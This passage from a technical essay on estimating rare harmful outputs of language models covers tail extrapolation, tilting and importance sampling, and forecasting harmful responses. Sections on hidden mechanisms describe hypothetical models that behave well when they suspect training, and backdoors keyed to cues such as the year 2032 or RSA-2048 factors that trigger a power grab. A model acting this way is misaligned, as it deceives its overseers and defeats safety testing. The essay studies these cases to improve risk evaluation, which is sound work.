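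This curve describes the target's logit, not its margin, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the target and its only competitor share a Gaussian component with standard deviation 3, and the target also has an independent Gaussian component with standard deviation 1. A tilt that raises the target's logit by 10 then raises its margin by only 1, because it also raises the competitor's logit by 9. The logit can also be Gaussian when the margin is not, as happens when the strongest competitor changes between prompts.

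The derivation works for any score, so the evaluator can tilt by the margin instead. In MHIS this means replacing the logit with the margin in the proposal and acceptance rules. Nobody has published such curves for the benchmark. They would also supply what the saddlepoint approximation needs. If the average margin reaches zero at strength $\theta^*$, then

$$w = \sqrt{2A}, \qquad u = \theta^*\,\sigma_{\theta^*},$$

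where $A$ is the area between the curve and zero from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta^*$, and $\sigma_{\theta^*}$ is the standard deviation of the margin at that strength. These values go directly into the Lugannani–Rice formula.

The curve's shape can also help distinguish skewness from clusters. In the earlier example where 1% of prompts formed a cluster near zero, the curve starts with a slope of 2.6, steepens to 11.3 around $\theta = 0.77$ as the tilted prompts switch from the large group to the small one, and then settles at 2.25. A skewed sum of many similar terms bends gradually, without this S-shape. A Markov chain may fail to cross between the groups, and separate chains will then give different results.

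*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) tilts a language model at many strengths, though with random completions instead of random prompts. The model had 8 million parameters and wrote stories from one fixed opening. The researchers tilted by a readability score and by the completion's log-probability, with ten strengths in each direction. They then combined the samples with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry that estimates all the normalising constants together. The reconstructed distributions were strongly non-Gaussian and extended to densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could reach with the same number of generated tokens.

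### The source of the margin in near misses

Cramér's corrections assume that many contributions shift together. To test this, the evaluator can take the 100 prompts with the highest margins, redraw the token at one position at a time from the input distribution, and record how much the margin falls. Ten redraws at each of 34 positions in every prompt take 34,000 model calls, about half the benchmark's budget.

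A prompt's excess is the amount by which its margin exceeds the mean. If many positions contribute to the excess, redrawing the token at one of them removes only a small part of it. In the example of 36 positions, a winning prompt with 15 contributing tokens has an excess of 11.4 logits, and redrawing one of those tokens removes 0.9 on average, or 8%. If a single token is responsible, redrawing that token removes nearly all of the excess, and redrawing any other has little effect.

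Tokens can also act together. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, redrawing either one usually removes the whole excess, so the two average drops in the logit add up to about twice the excess. A total well above the excess is therefore a sign of interaction, and the evaluator should redraw those positions together.

Near misses may also share a feature, such as the same final letter, which the evaluator can use to define a separate cluster.

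In an ordinary sample of 65,536, the top 100 prompts start only about 3 standard deviations above the mean. Margins that far out may have different causes from those at 6 standard deviations, especially in heavy-tailed sums. Repeating the test on tilted prompts, whose margins are closer to zero, guards against this.

### Importance sampling as a referee

Importance sampling can resolve differences between extrapolations because it uses prompts that produce the target output. This works only if the sampler found enough of those prompts and the estimate doesn't depend mainly on a few of them.

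The usual measure is the effective sample size. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) defines it as $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to the number of samples, when all the weights are equal. For a rare output, the evaluator should include only the prompts that produce it. Ordinary sampling weights every prompt equally, so the effective sample size over all prompts equals the number of samples even if none of them produces the output. With independent samples, an effective sample size of 100 among the successes means a relative standard error of about 10%.

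The number of samples needed depends on how closely the sampling distribution matches the ideal one, which here is the input distribution restricted to successful prompts. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that importance sampling takes about $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal distribution from the sampling one. Sampling ordinary prompts gives $D = \log(1/p)$ and so requires about $1/p$ samples, or a billion when $p = 10^{-9}$. For a Gaussian margin at $z = 6$, a tilt that moves the average margin to zero reduces $e^D$ to about 6. A precise estimate takes more samples than this, but 1,000 independent ones would give a standard error of about 8%.

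Even a well-placed tilt becomes less efficient as the event becomes rarer. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in systems driven by Gaussian noise, the relative error of a standard tilted sampler grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ when the noise strength $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The error therefore grows as $\sqrt{z}$, where $z$ is the distance, so moving from $z = 4.26$ to $z = 6$ raises it by only about 20%.

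A badly placed tilt is more dangerous. Li and colleagues assume that one point dominates the rare event and warn that otherwise the tilted sampler can be less accurate than direct sampling. They also note that a poor sampling distribution can produce infinite variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which reaches the target distribution through gradual intermediate steps.

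For prompts with a finite vocabulary, the weights are finite but can be very large. If a tilt makes each of three tokens 1,000 times less likely, a prompt containing all three can have a weight of around $10^9$. An estimate that depends mostly on one or two such prompts is not reliable enough to judge other methods.

Judging an MHIS sample by its weights alone overestimates how much information it contains, because successive prompts are similar. Wu and Hilton ran 32 random walks and recorded 2,048 prompts from each, after discarding the first 1,024. Each step replaces at most one token, so a walk needs at least 33 steps to replace every token in a 33-token prompt. The walks therefore replaced the whole prompt at most about 2,000 times across the 65,536 recorded prompts.

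Dorman and colleagues describe some useful safeguards for Markov chains:

- They discard the first 10% of each chain.
- They compare the variation between chains with the variation within them, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, and drop all samples from any tilt strength where it is 1.1 or more.
- They resample whole chains to obtain confidence intervals.
- They compare the final estimates with those from the first half of each run.

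The last comparison in the experiment showed that some tail estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially with longer runs.

Repeated runs must agree before an estimate can be trusted, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs of GA-AMLS and QLD agreed closely even where the estimates were far off. Importance samplers don't rely on the same assumptions about activations, but all their runs can still miss the same successful prompts. Agreement is more convincing when the chains start from very different prompts.

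The evaluator should not treat an estimate of zero as a measurement and average it with other estimates. The evaluator should also check that a sampler reproduces probabilities known from direct counting before relying on it for rarer targets.

### From findings to an estimator

The table shows which range to choose provisionally, given the results of the checks. "Small" means that the corrections and their sampling error together change the probability by less than a factor of two.

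| Findings | Placement | Suitable estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Small corrections; little gap on commoner events; straight tilt curve for the margin | Central, or lower part of moderate | Gaussian tail formula |
| Second correction at most about half the first; gap grows roughly as $z^2$; smoothly bending tilt curve; many contributions | Upper part of moderate | Gaussian with corrections, or saddlepoint approximation from the tilt curve |
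| Second correction as large as the first or larger; many contributions | Large deviation | Saddlepoint approximation from the tilt curve, or importance sampling |
| S-shaped tilt curve; near misses share a feature | Different for each cluster | Separate estimate for each cluster, weighted by its share of prompts |
| One contribution supplies most of the excess | Outside the three ranges | The tail of that contribution, or importance sampling aimed at it |
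| Conflicting checks; no successful prompts found | Undetermined | An upper limit from ordinary sampling; QLD or GA-AMLS only as a rough indication |

The first row is hard to establish for the rarest outputs, because at $z = 6$ an evaluator needs more than 600,000 prompts to confirm that the corrections are small, even if the margin is exactly Gaussian. In the last row, the evaluator has no small number to report.

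### A worked case

Suppose a prompt has 34 positions, and each adds an independent, gamma-distributed amount to the target's margin, with mean 2, standard deviation 1, skewness 1 and excess kurtosis 1.5. Subtracting a fixed 98 logits makes the mean margin −30. The margin's standard deviation is 5.83, so $z$ is 5.14 and the Gaussian formula gives a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The true probability is $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so a sample of 65,536 ordinary prompts would probably contain no successes.

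The margin has a skewness of 0.17, which is about 18 standard errors from zero, and an excess kurtosis of 0.044. The two corrections to the natural log of the estimate are $+3.89$ and $-1.29$. The first alone raises the estimate to $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and both together give $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Sampling error would typically change the second estimate by a factor of 1.8.

Lowering the threshold confirms that the upper tail is heavy. About 130 margins should lie at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 66 under a Gaussian, and 21 should lie at least 3.72 above it, compared with 6.6. A Gaussian would give the same counts at distances 0.21 and 0.31 smaller, and both gaps are about $0.022z^2$, where $z$ is the measured distance. Extending that pattern to $z = 5.14$ gives a gap of 0.58 and a probability of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. This agrees with the true value more closely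 than an evaluator should expect, because sampling error in the count of 130 would alone change the result by a factor of about 1.4.

Tilting by the margin produces a smooth curve.

| Tilt strength $\theta$ | Average margin | Straight line for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| 0.2 | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| 0.4 | −13.0 | −16.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −9.6 |

The average margin reaches zero at $\theta^* = 0.61$, not at the straight line's 0.88. The area $A$ is 10.3, which gives $w = 4.54$. With $u = 5.14$, the Lugannani–Rice formula gives a tail probability of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

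Among prompts with margins near zero, redrawing any one token lowers the margin by an average of 0.88 logits, or 1/34 of the excess, and no position dominates. The case belongs in the upper part of the moderate range because each position's contribution is only moderately skewed and the second correction is a third of the first. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio $z/\sqrt{34} = 0.88$ might have called it a large deviation.

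Importance sampling can confirm the answer here. Because the positions are independent, the evaluator can draw 1,000 independent prompts at $\theta = 0.61$. About half succeed, the effective sample size is about 140, and the estimate has a standard error of 8%. That is precise enough to reject the Gaussian figure, which is 19 times too low, and usually enough to show that the two-term correction, at $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, is also somewhat low.

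## Can ordinary samples miss a separate cause of harm?

The checks so far use prompts that the evaluator has sampled or can reach from the sample in small steps. They depend on the harmful output being an extreme case of variation that those prompts already show. But a model may contain a mechanism that has no effect on ordinary prompts and causes harm only when a rare cue appears.

### A cue in one prompt per billion

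Suppose the margin is Gaussian across ordinary prompts, with a mean 8 standard deviations below zero. Suppose also that one prompt in a billion contains a cue that raises the margin by 10 standard deviations. The margin is positive on about 98% of those prompts, so the target's true probability is $9.8 \times 10^{-10}$. The Gaussian formula gives $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$, about 1.6 million times too low.

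A sample of 65,536 prompts has about a 7 in 100,000 chance of including the cue. The cue also barely changes the exact moments of the distribution, adding $10^{-9} \times 10^4 = 10^{-5}$ to the standardised fourth moment and less to the lower ones.

| Quantity | Change due to the cue | Standard error from 65,536 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, in standard deviations | $10^{-8}$ | 0.004 |
| Variance | $10^{-7}$ | 0.006 |
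| Skewness | $10^{-6}$ | 0.010 |
| Excess kurtosis | $10^{-5}$ | 0.019 |

Reducing the standard error of the kurtosis to $10^{-5}$ would take about 240 billion prompts, and a sample that large would already include about 240 prompts with the cue. Even if the evaluator knew the exact skewness and kurtosis, Cramér's first two corrections would raise the estimate by only 0.2%. The cue would strongly affect the correction from the seventh cumulant, but a sample's cumulants reflect the cue only if the sample contains it.

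An exact tilt curve would also reveal the cue, because the average margin would jump by 10 standard deviations at a strength of about 2.1 divided by the standard deviation. However, MHIS changes one token at a time. If the cue consists of several tokens that have no effect separately, the gradient won't point toward the combination and the random walk will probably never find it. The measured curve would then stay straight, as it would for a Gaussian margin.

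None of the three ranges describes this output. On prompts with the cue, the model usually produces the target. On all other prompts the target is practically impossible, and $z = 8$ correctly measures how far away it is. But the harm comes from prompts with the cue, and the sample contains no information about those. This case also differs from one where a single large term dominates the margin, because such a term varies on ordinary prompts too.

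### Why a search may fail

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out why the Center wants to estimate such risks. It imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. The usual safeguard is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model until those inputs are safe. The essay gives three reasons why this may not be enough:

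- Users may try inputs that the red team did not consider.
- Some users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the red team had.
- A capable model may deliberately avoid harmful actions when it suspects that it is in training.

A model that hides its behaviour in this way would probably still mistake training for deployment occasionally. The red team might never see such a mistake, but because one could happen, the model would have a higher probability of harm than a benign model. The essay argues that even a rough estimate of this probability could distinguish the two, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to produce by accident.

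In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, testers could change the dates on newspaper articles. The model might still detect other wrong details, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers don't know how to fill in, so that at least one combination might be convincing. Testers would need a way to estimate the probability that the model misbehaves, but they would not have to find the convincing combination.

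### Estimating from the model's internal structure

As the earlier hash example showed, an evaluator can sometimes estimate the probability of a harmful output without finding one. SHA-256, a standard hash function, converts any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model causes harm when the first 30 bits of its prompt's hash are all zero. Prompts that almost meet this condition don't help find one that does, so a search would have to try about a billion prompts. An evaluator who knows about the hash check can treat each bit as an independent coin flip, which gives a probability of $2^{-30}$, or $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$.

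The evaluator has to discover the hash check first, and margins on ordinary prompts would not reveal it. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes looking for such mechanisms inside the model. In its example, the catastrophe detector flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If researchers found a feature behind each direction, and each feature was active on 1% of inputs, then assuming independence, the probability of all 20 being active at once would be $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

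Hilton describes a similar case with three neurons that each detect one detail of the trigger. Suppose each neuron fires on one prompt in a thousand. In a sample of 65,536 prompts, each neuron would fire about 66 times, enough to estimate its rate. If the neurons are independent, all three fire together with probability $10^{-9}$, so the sample would almost certainly not include the harmful combination. An evaluator could still discover from the model's weights that the combination causes harm, and multiply the three rates to estimate its probability.

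The independence assumption can fail badly. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that models one layer at a time may treat them as two independent coin flips, which gives a 50% chance of agreement. If the network required 20 such checks to succeed, the estimate would be about one in a million for an event that always happens. The Center concludes that a good estimator must consider all the layers together.

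The existing activation methods do not search for mechanisms of this kind. QLD and GA-AMLS use final-layer activations recorded on ordinary prompts, so their data include nothing about a mechanism that was never active on those prompts. Hilton says the methods the Center hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more.

### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and became sceptical of its plans. ARC recommends his series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, to readers who want to understand objections to its work. In the post on low-probability estimation, Matolcsi calls good estimation "an extremely hard, potentially impossible problem".

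One of his objections is that a model's weights don't determine how often its features occur together. He imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But if a prompt with one property has a 10% chance of having the second, and a prompt with two has a 10% chance of having the third, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 250,000 times higher. The sample would still probably contain no prompt with all three. This problem doesn't arise in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where the distribution of prompts is known exactly, but it would arise with real users.

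Matolcsi also describes a trigger that testers cannot produce, an example he credits to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave well until a prompt contains the correct factors, which are easy to check by multiplication, and then try to seize power. If each factor has 1,024 bits, the chance that a random number of that length is one of them is roughly $10^{-308}$. Even if testers estimated this risk perfectly, it would be far too small to influence training.

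Hilton suggests a possible way around this for hash functions. The evaluator could define the input distribution implicitly, as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, without producing any of them. In principle, the evaluator could do the same for prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048, but would first have to suspect this trigger.

The final objection is that many rare outputs have too many possible causes. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to answer ten random dictionary words with a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability. He also notes that the Center's method performed worse than importance sampling in its experiments.

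The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimation is infeasible in general because the problem is at least NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. The Center hopes for estimates that are "competitive" with the model or its training process. For example, if a deceptive model expects to see a particular input, the estimate should take that expectation into account. Matolcsi finds this standard unclear. If it means extracting the model's own forecast of when its trigger will appear, he argues, the Center would have to solve the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to reveal information it may conceal.

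In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher at the Center agreed that very small estimates could be "lost in the noise" and listed this among the objections that worried them most. The researcher later accepted that any realistic application must also deal with facts about the world that can only come from data. They saw one possible exception, a formally specified input distribution with a formally specified catastrophe. The benchmark fits this description, but the researcher did not find this kind of application especially compelling.

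### The Center's later position

In his 2025 talk, Hilton presented the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that analyses the structure of the computation can estimate it at least as well. The method may need "advice" that points out the relevant structure. Hilton gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger in a model, which may be impossible to detect efficiently without such advice. So an evaluator might not find the mechanism even if the conjecture is true. Hilton also said that the Center had not demonstrated the principle in realistic transformers.

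Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes getting this advice by monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms, because the finished model might hide some structures. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid a mechanism this well, inspecting the finished model would not reveal it.

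According to the same post, the estimators that the Center wants to build should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Gaussian extrapolation makes this assumption when it extends the pattern of sampled prompts to unsampled ones. However, the post also says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

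A researcher who had returned to the Center replied to part of Matolcsi's criticism in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The Center now aims to explain everything a model computes and to use samples only to learn about the input data. The correlation between untrue and unkind prompts would then be a fact about the data, which researchers could try to measure. But if prompts with both properties are rare enough, researchers would again have too few examples to measure it.

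*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the Center's executive director, gives less than even odds that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable. It gives about a 10% chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. Those goals include answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. According to the post, nobody can yet use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple randomly generated maths problems.

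### What a diagnosis can claim

Let $q$ be the probability that a prompt activates a mechanism that was inactive throughout the sample, and $h$ the probability that such a prompt produces the harmful output. If $p_0$ is the probability of that output on all other prompts, the total is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,h.$$

Extrapolation from ordinary prompts estimates only $p_0$. In the one-in-a-billion cue example, $p_0$ is $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$, but $qh$ is $9.8 \times 10^{-10}$ and accounts for almost all of the risk.

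An evaluator can therefore claim that an output lies in a particular range, with a particular probability, only by assuming that no unseen mechanism produces it. Without that assumption, 65,536 prompts with no harmful outputs support only an upper limit of about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, however small the extrapolated figure is. Lowering that limit would require more prompts or evidence about $q$ from another source, such as an analysis of the model's internals or its training.

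Even a slight suspicion of a hidden mechanism can add more to the estimated probability of harm than the extrapolation does. If the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model responds to the cue in the example, the probability of harm averaged over this uncertainty is about $10^{-11}$, or 16,000 times the Gaussian estimate. A sample with no harmful outputs hardly reduces that 1%, because a model with the mechanism would produce such a sample more than 99.99% of the time.

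The value of $q$ also depends on the input distribution. If the cue shows that the year is 2032, $q$ could be $10^{-9}$ in testing and close to 1 when that year arrives.

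## Does the diagnosis carry over to whole harmful responses?

In the benchmark, the event is a single token receiving the highest logit. Developers usually worry more about a whole response, such as working instructions for a weapon, and deployed models usually sample tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one. Both differences change what the probability means and remove the single margin that the evaluator was extrapolating.

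### Three different probabilities

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, and $h(x,y)$ a test that equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. An evaluator could want any of three probabilities:

- The *fixed-decoding probability* is the share of random prompts that lead to a harmful response at temperature 0. Wu and Hilton's benchmark measures this for a single token.
- The *single-prompt probability*, $p(x)$, is the share of harmful responses among those the model samples for one prompt.
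- The *combined probability* lets both the prompt and the response vary. It is the average of $p(x)$ over the input distribution.

Suppose one model has $p(x) = 10^{-6}$ for every prompt, while another always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. Both have a combined probability of $10^{-6}$. If the most likely tokens always form a harmless response in the first model, its fixed-decoding probability is zero, while the second model's is $10^{-6}$. A user who sends the same prompt a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response from the first model, whereas repeating a prompt doesn't change the chance of getting one from the second.

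Real models can respond harmfully to many more requests under repeated random sampling than at temperature 0. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

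### Why one token's margin is not enough

A model samples a response one token at a time, so the response's probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.8, the whole response has probability $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Ordinary harmless responses are therefore extremely improbable too, and a low log-probability is not a sign of harm.

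The single-prompt probability adds up all the harmful responses:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,h(x,y)=1} p(y \mid x).$$

The logarithm of the total probability of harmful responses is not a sum over tokens, so the limit theorems do not apply to it directly. They might describe how the log-probability varies between sampled responses. However, Dorman and colleagues found that this distribution was strongly non-Gaussian in their experiment, which they attribute to each token's dependence on the earlier ones. Because of this dependence, a response of 100 tokens does not supply 100 independent contributions.

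At temperature 0, a margin for harm does exist on paper. The model outputs $y$ only if every token of $y$ has a positive margin given the tokens before it, so the smallest of those margins decides. Harm occurs when this smallest margin is positive for some harmful response:

$$m_H(x) = \max_{y\,:\,h(x,y)=1}\; \min_t\; m_{y_t}(x, y_{<t}).$$

Computing this directly would require searching every harmful response. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of only 10 tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). The formula also combines minimums and maximums instead of adding terms, so a response's length is no reason to expect a Gaussian.

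One token may still matter a great deal if it determines whether the model refuses or complies. For a fixed prompt at temperature 1, the softmax gives that token's probability exactly, so the evaluator doesn't need to extrapolate it, but still has to know how often each opening leads to harm. Suppose a compliant opening has probability $10^{-7}$ and leads to harm 20% of the time. It adds $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to the total probability of harm. If the remaining responses open with a refusal and one in a million of them turns harmful, they add 50 times as much, which the evaluator can't learn from the opening token's probability.

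### What could replace the margin

The obvious substitute for a logit is a score from a judge, a second model that rates how harmful a response is. This score takes more compute, because the evaluator has to generate the whole response and then run the judge.

Judge scores can also be too coarse to extrapolate. The judge that Angell and colleagues use for harmful requests gives only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. Suppose 4% of sampled responses score 0.25 and the rest score 0. The threshold is then 15.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian tail puts the probability of a harmful response at about $10^{-51}$. The true probability could be $10^{-4}$ or zero, since the responses that score 0.25 are very little evidence of how often a response would score 0.75 or more.

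Judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the estimated probability of harm will be about $10^{-4}$ even for a model that never causes harm. To establish a probability of $10^{-9}$, an evaluator needs a judge with a false alarm rate below $10^{-9}$, or must check the flagged responses another way. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge misses.

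A yes-or-no label is even harder to use in a search. In principle, tilting by the label with a strength of about 20.7 would make a response with probability $10^{-9}$ appear half the time. But all harmless responses have the same label, so the label can't guide a Markov chain towards the harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting by a graded proxy instead, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe content.

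The readability experiment shows how a proxy can fail. A high score should mean that text is hard to read, but the most extreme responses were often nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times. Among ordinary responses, those with higher scores had slightly lower log-probabilities, but the repetitive responses had both high scores and high log-probabilities. The extreme scores therefore came partly from a pattern absent from typical responses.

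Yang and colleagues describe the ideal score, which is the probability that a partly written response will end in harm. Before the first token, this score equals $p(x)$, the probability being estimated, so computing it requires already knowing $p(x)$. Training a model to predict the score would require harmful examples, and ordinary sampling produces only about one for every $1/p(x)$ responses.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

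The most direct comparison of Gaussian and other tails for realistic behaviours comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure $p(x)$ on a small set of prompts and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest prompts in a much larger set. They first convert it to a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x)),$$

which rises with $p(x)$ and can take any value.

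Their method uses extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws, whereas Cramér's theorem concerns the sum of many terms. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family and approximate the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, by

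$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores, with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has $p(x)$ of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

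The baseline, called log-normal, fits a Gaussian using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. It resembles GLD, but the score measures a response's probability instead of a token's margin. For misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They also tested misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the background instructions that developers give a model. The table shows the average error in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of 10.

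| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p(x)$ in a larger set, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with $p(x)$ above a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Gaussian underestimated the highest $p(x)$ in 72% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 34% for the Gumbel tail. The Gaussian's error was much larger when it forecast the share of prompts above a threshold, because a small error in the score greatly changes the tail probability. The true shares were mostly between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, which correspond to at most about 4.3 standard deviations under a Gaussian. If the true share is $10^{-4}$ and the estimate is $10^{-8}$, the measured and Gaussian-equivalent distances differ by 1.9 standard deviations. Gaussian extrapolation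 can therefore fail badly on realistic behaviours at probabilities well above $10^{-9}$.

The straight line was more accurate, but it is also an assumption. When the researchers plotted the extreme scores from sampled responses, many but not all of the plots looked roughly straight. They suggest testing the fit for each forecast as future work. They checked forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set, so they could verify the tail only to about one prompt in 100,000. Extending the line to billions of prompts is untested, as is using it for a different kind of prompt.

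Most of the misuse results concern one fixed sentence, or one keyword within it, because their probabilities can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. A response that gives the same information in different words does not count. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues counted any response containing the keyword and sampled 100 to 500 responses for each of 10,000 prompts. The average error for the highest $p(x)$ was only 0.17, but this task was easier. A sample of 100 cannot measure probabilities below 1%, so most of the measured probabilities lay within two orders of magnitude. The Gaussian baseline had too little data for a comparison because many prompts produced no response containing the keyword.

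Jones and colleagues also observed that many prompts together can be risky even when no single prompt is.

### Sampling whole responses

Three of the recent works use importance sampling to estimate the single-prompt probability. They assume that the sampling distribution covers every important kind of harmful response, but they don't assume a Gaussian.

Dorman and colleagues cut the current response at a random position, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to its score. Because the model writes the new ending, the model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule, and only the change in score matters. But only about 1% of proposals replace the first token of a 100-token response, and those proposals discard almost everything that made the old response extreme. The method may therefore have trouble when an early token determines whether the model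 refuses or complies. Samples from neighbouring tilt strengths must also overlap, which is difficult if a small increase in strength suddenly changes the kind of response.

They compared their results with 4.2 million directly sampled responses, enough to check probabilities down to about $10^{-6}$. Below that, they have confidence intervals for their estimates but nothing independent to check them against. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities and report that it found no examples of events rarer than about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the small changes between successive responses, which make isolated groups of rare responses hard to find.

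Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that responds harmfully more often. On harmful requests and two kinds of misaligned behaviour, they matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report probability estimates of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples.

Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, that gives one expected hit, a relative standard error of 100%, and a 37% chance of no hits. The researchers left out requests with no hits, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities below $10^{-4}$. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

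Rewording that request changed the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial versions of it, and the riskiest version had an estimated probability of $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. If that estimate is right, the average over the 25 versions is at least $6 \times 10^{-5}$, about 12 million times the estimate for the original wording. Measuring only the original would therefore be a poor guide to the combined probability.

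They also used the measured values to predict the highest $p(x)$ among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for testing, so almost every request would have had versions in both groups. The test set was also little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. This test therefore required much less extrapolation than that of Jones and colleagues.

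Long responses make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of one probability ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2, and if it is roughly Gaussian, 1,000 samples give about as much precision as 18 equally weighted ones. Over 400 tokens, the standard deviation is 4, and a few responses would carry most of the total weight in any sample of practical size.

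In September 2026, Yang and colleagues addressed this problem by training the altered model. One part of the training makes the event more common, and another limits how far the altered model departs from the original. They used the effective sample size to adjust the balance between the two. The training does not need examples of the event, which may be impossible to collect when the event is very rare.

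The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). The events had probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, each with an independently estimated reference value. For events between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ that depend on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) for events rarer than $10^{-7}$.

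Among the five works, these results reach the lowest verified probabilities for sampled responses. Researchers chose these events because they could calculate or measure their probabilities reliably, and identifying the events does not require judging harm. The results therefore support the sampling method at $10^{-9}$, but they do not show that a judge can recognise harm at that probability.

### Extrapolating between two models

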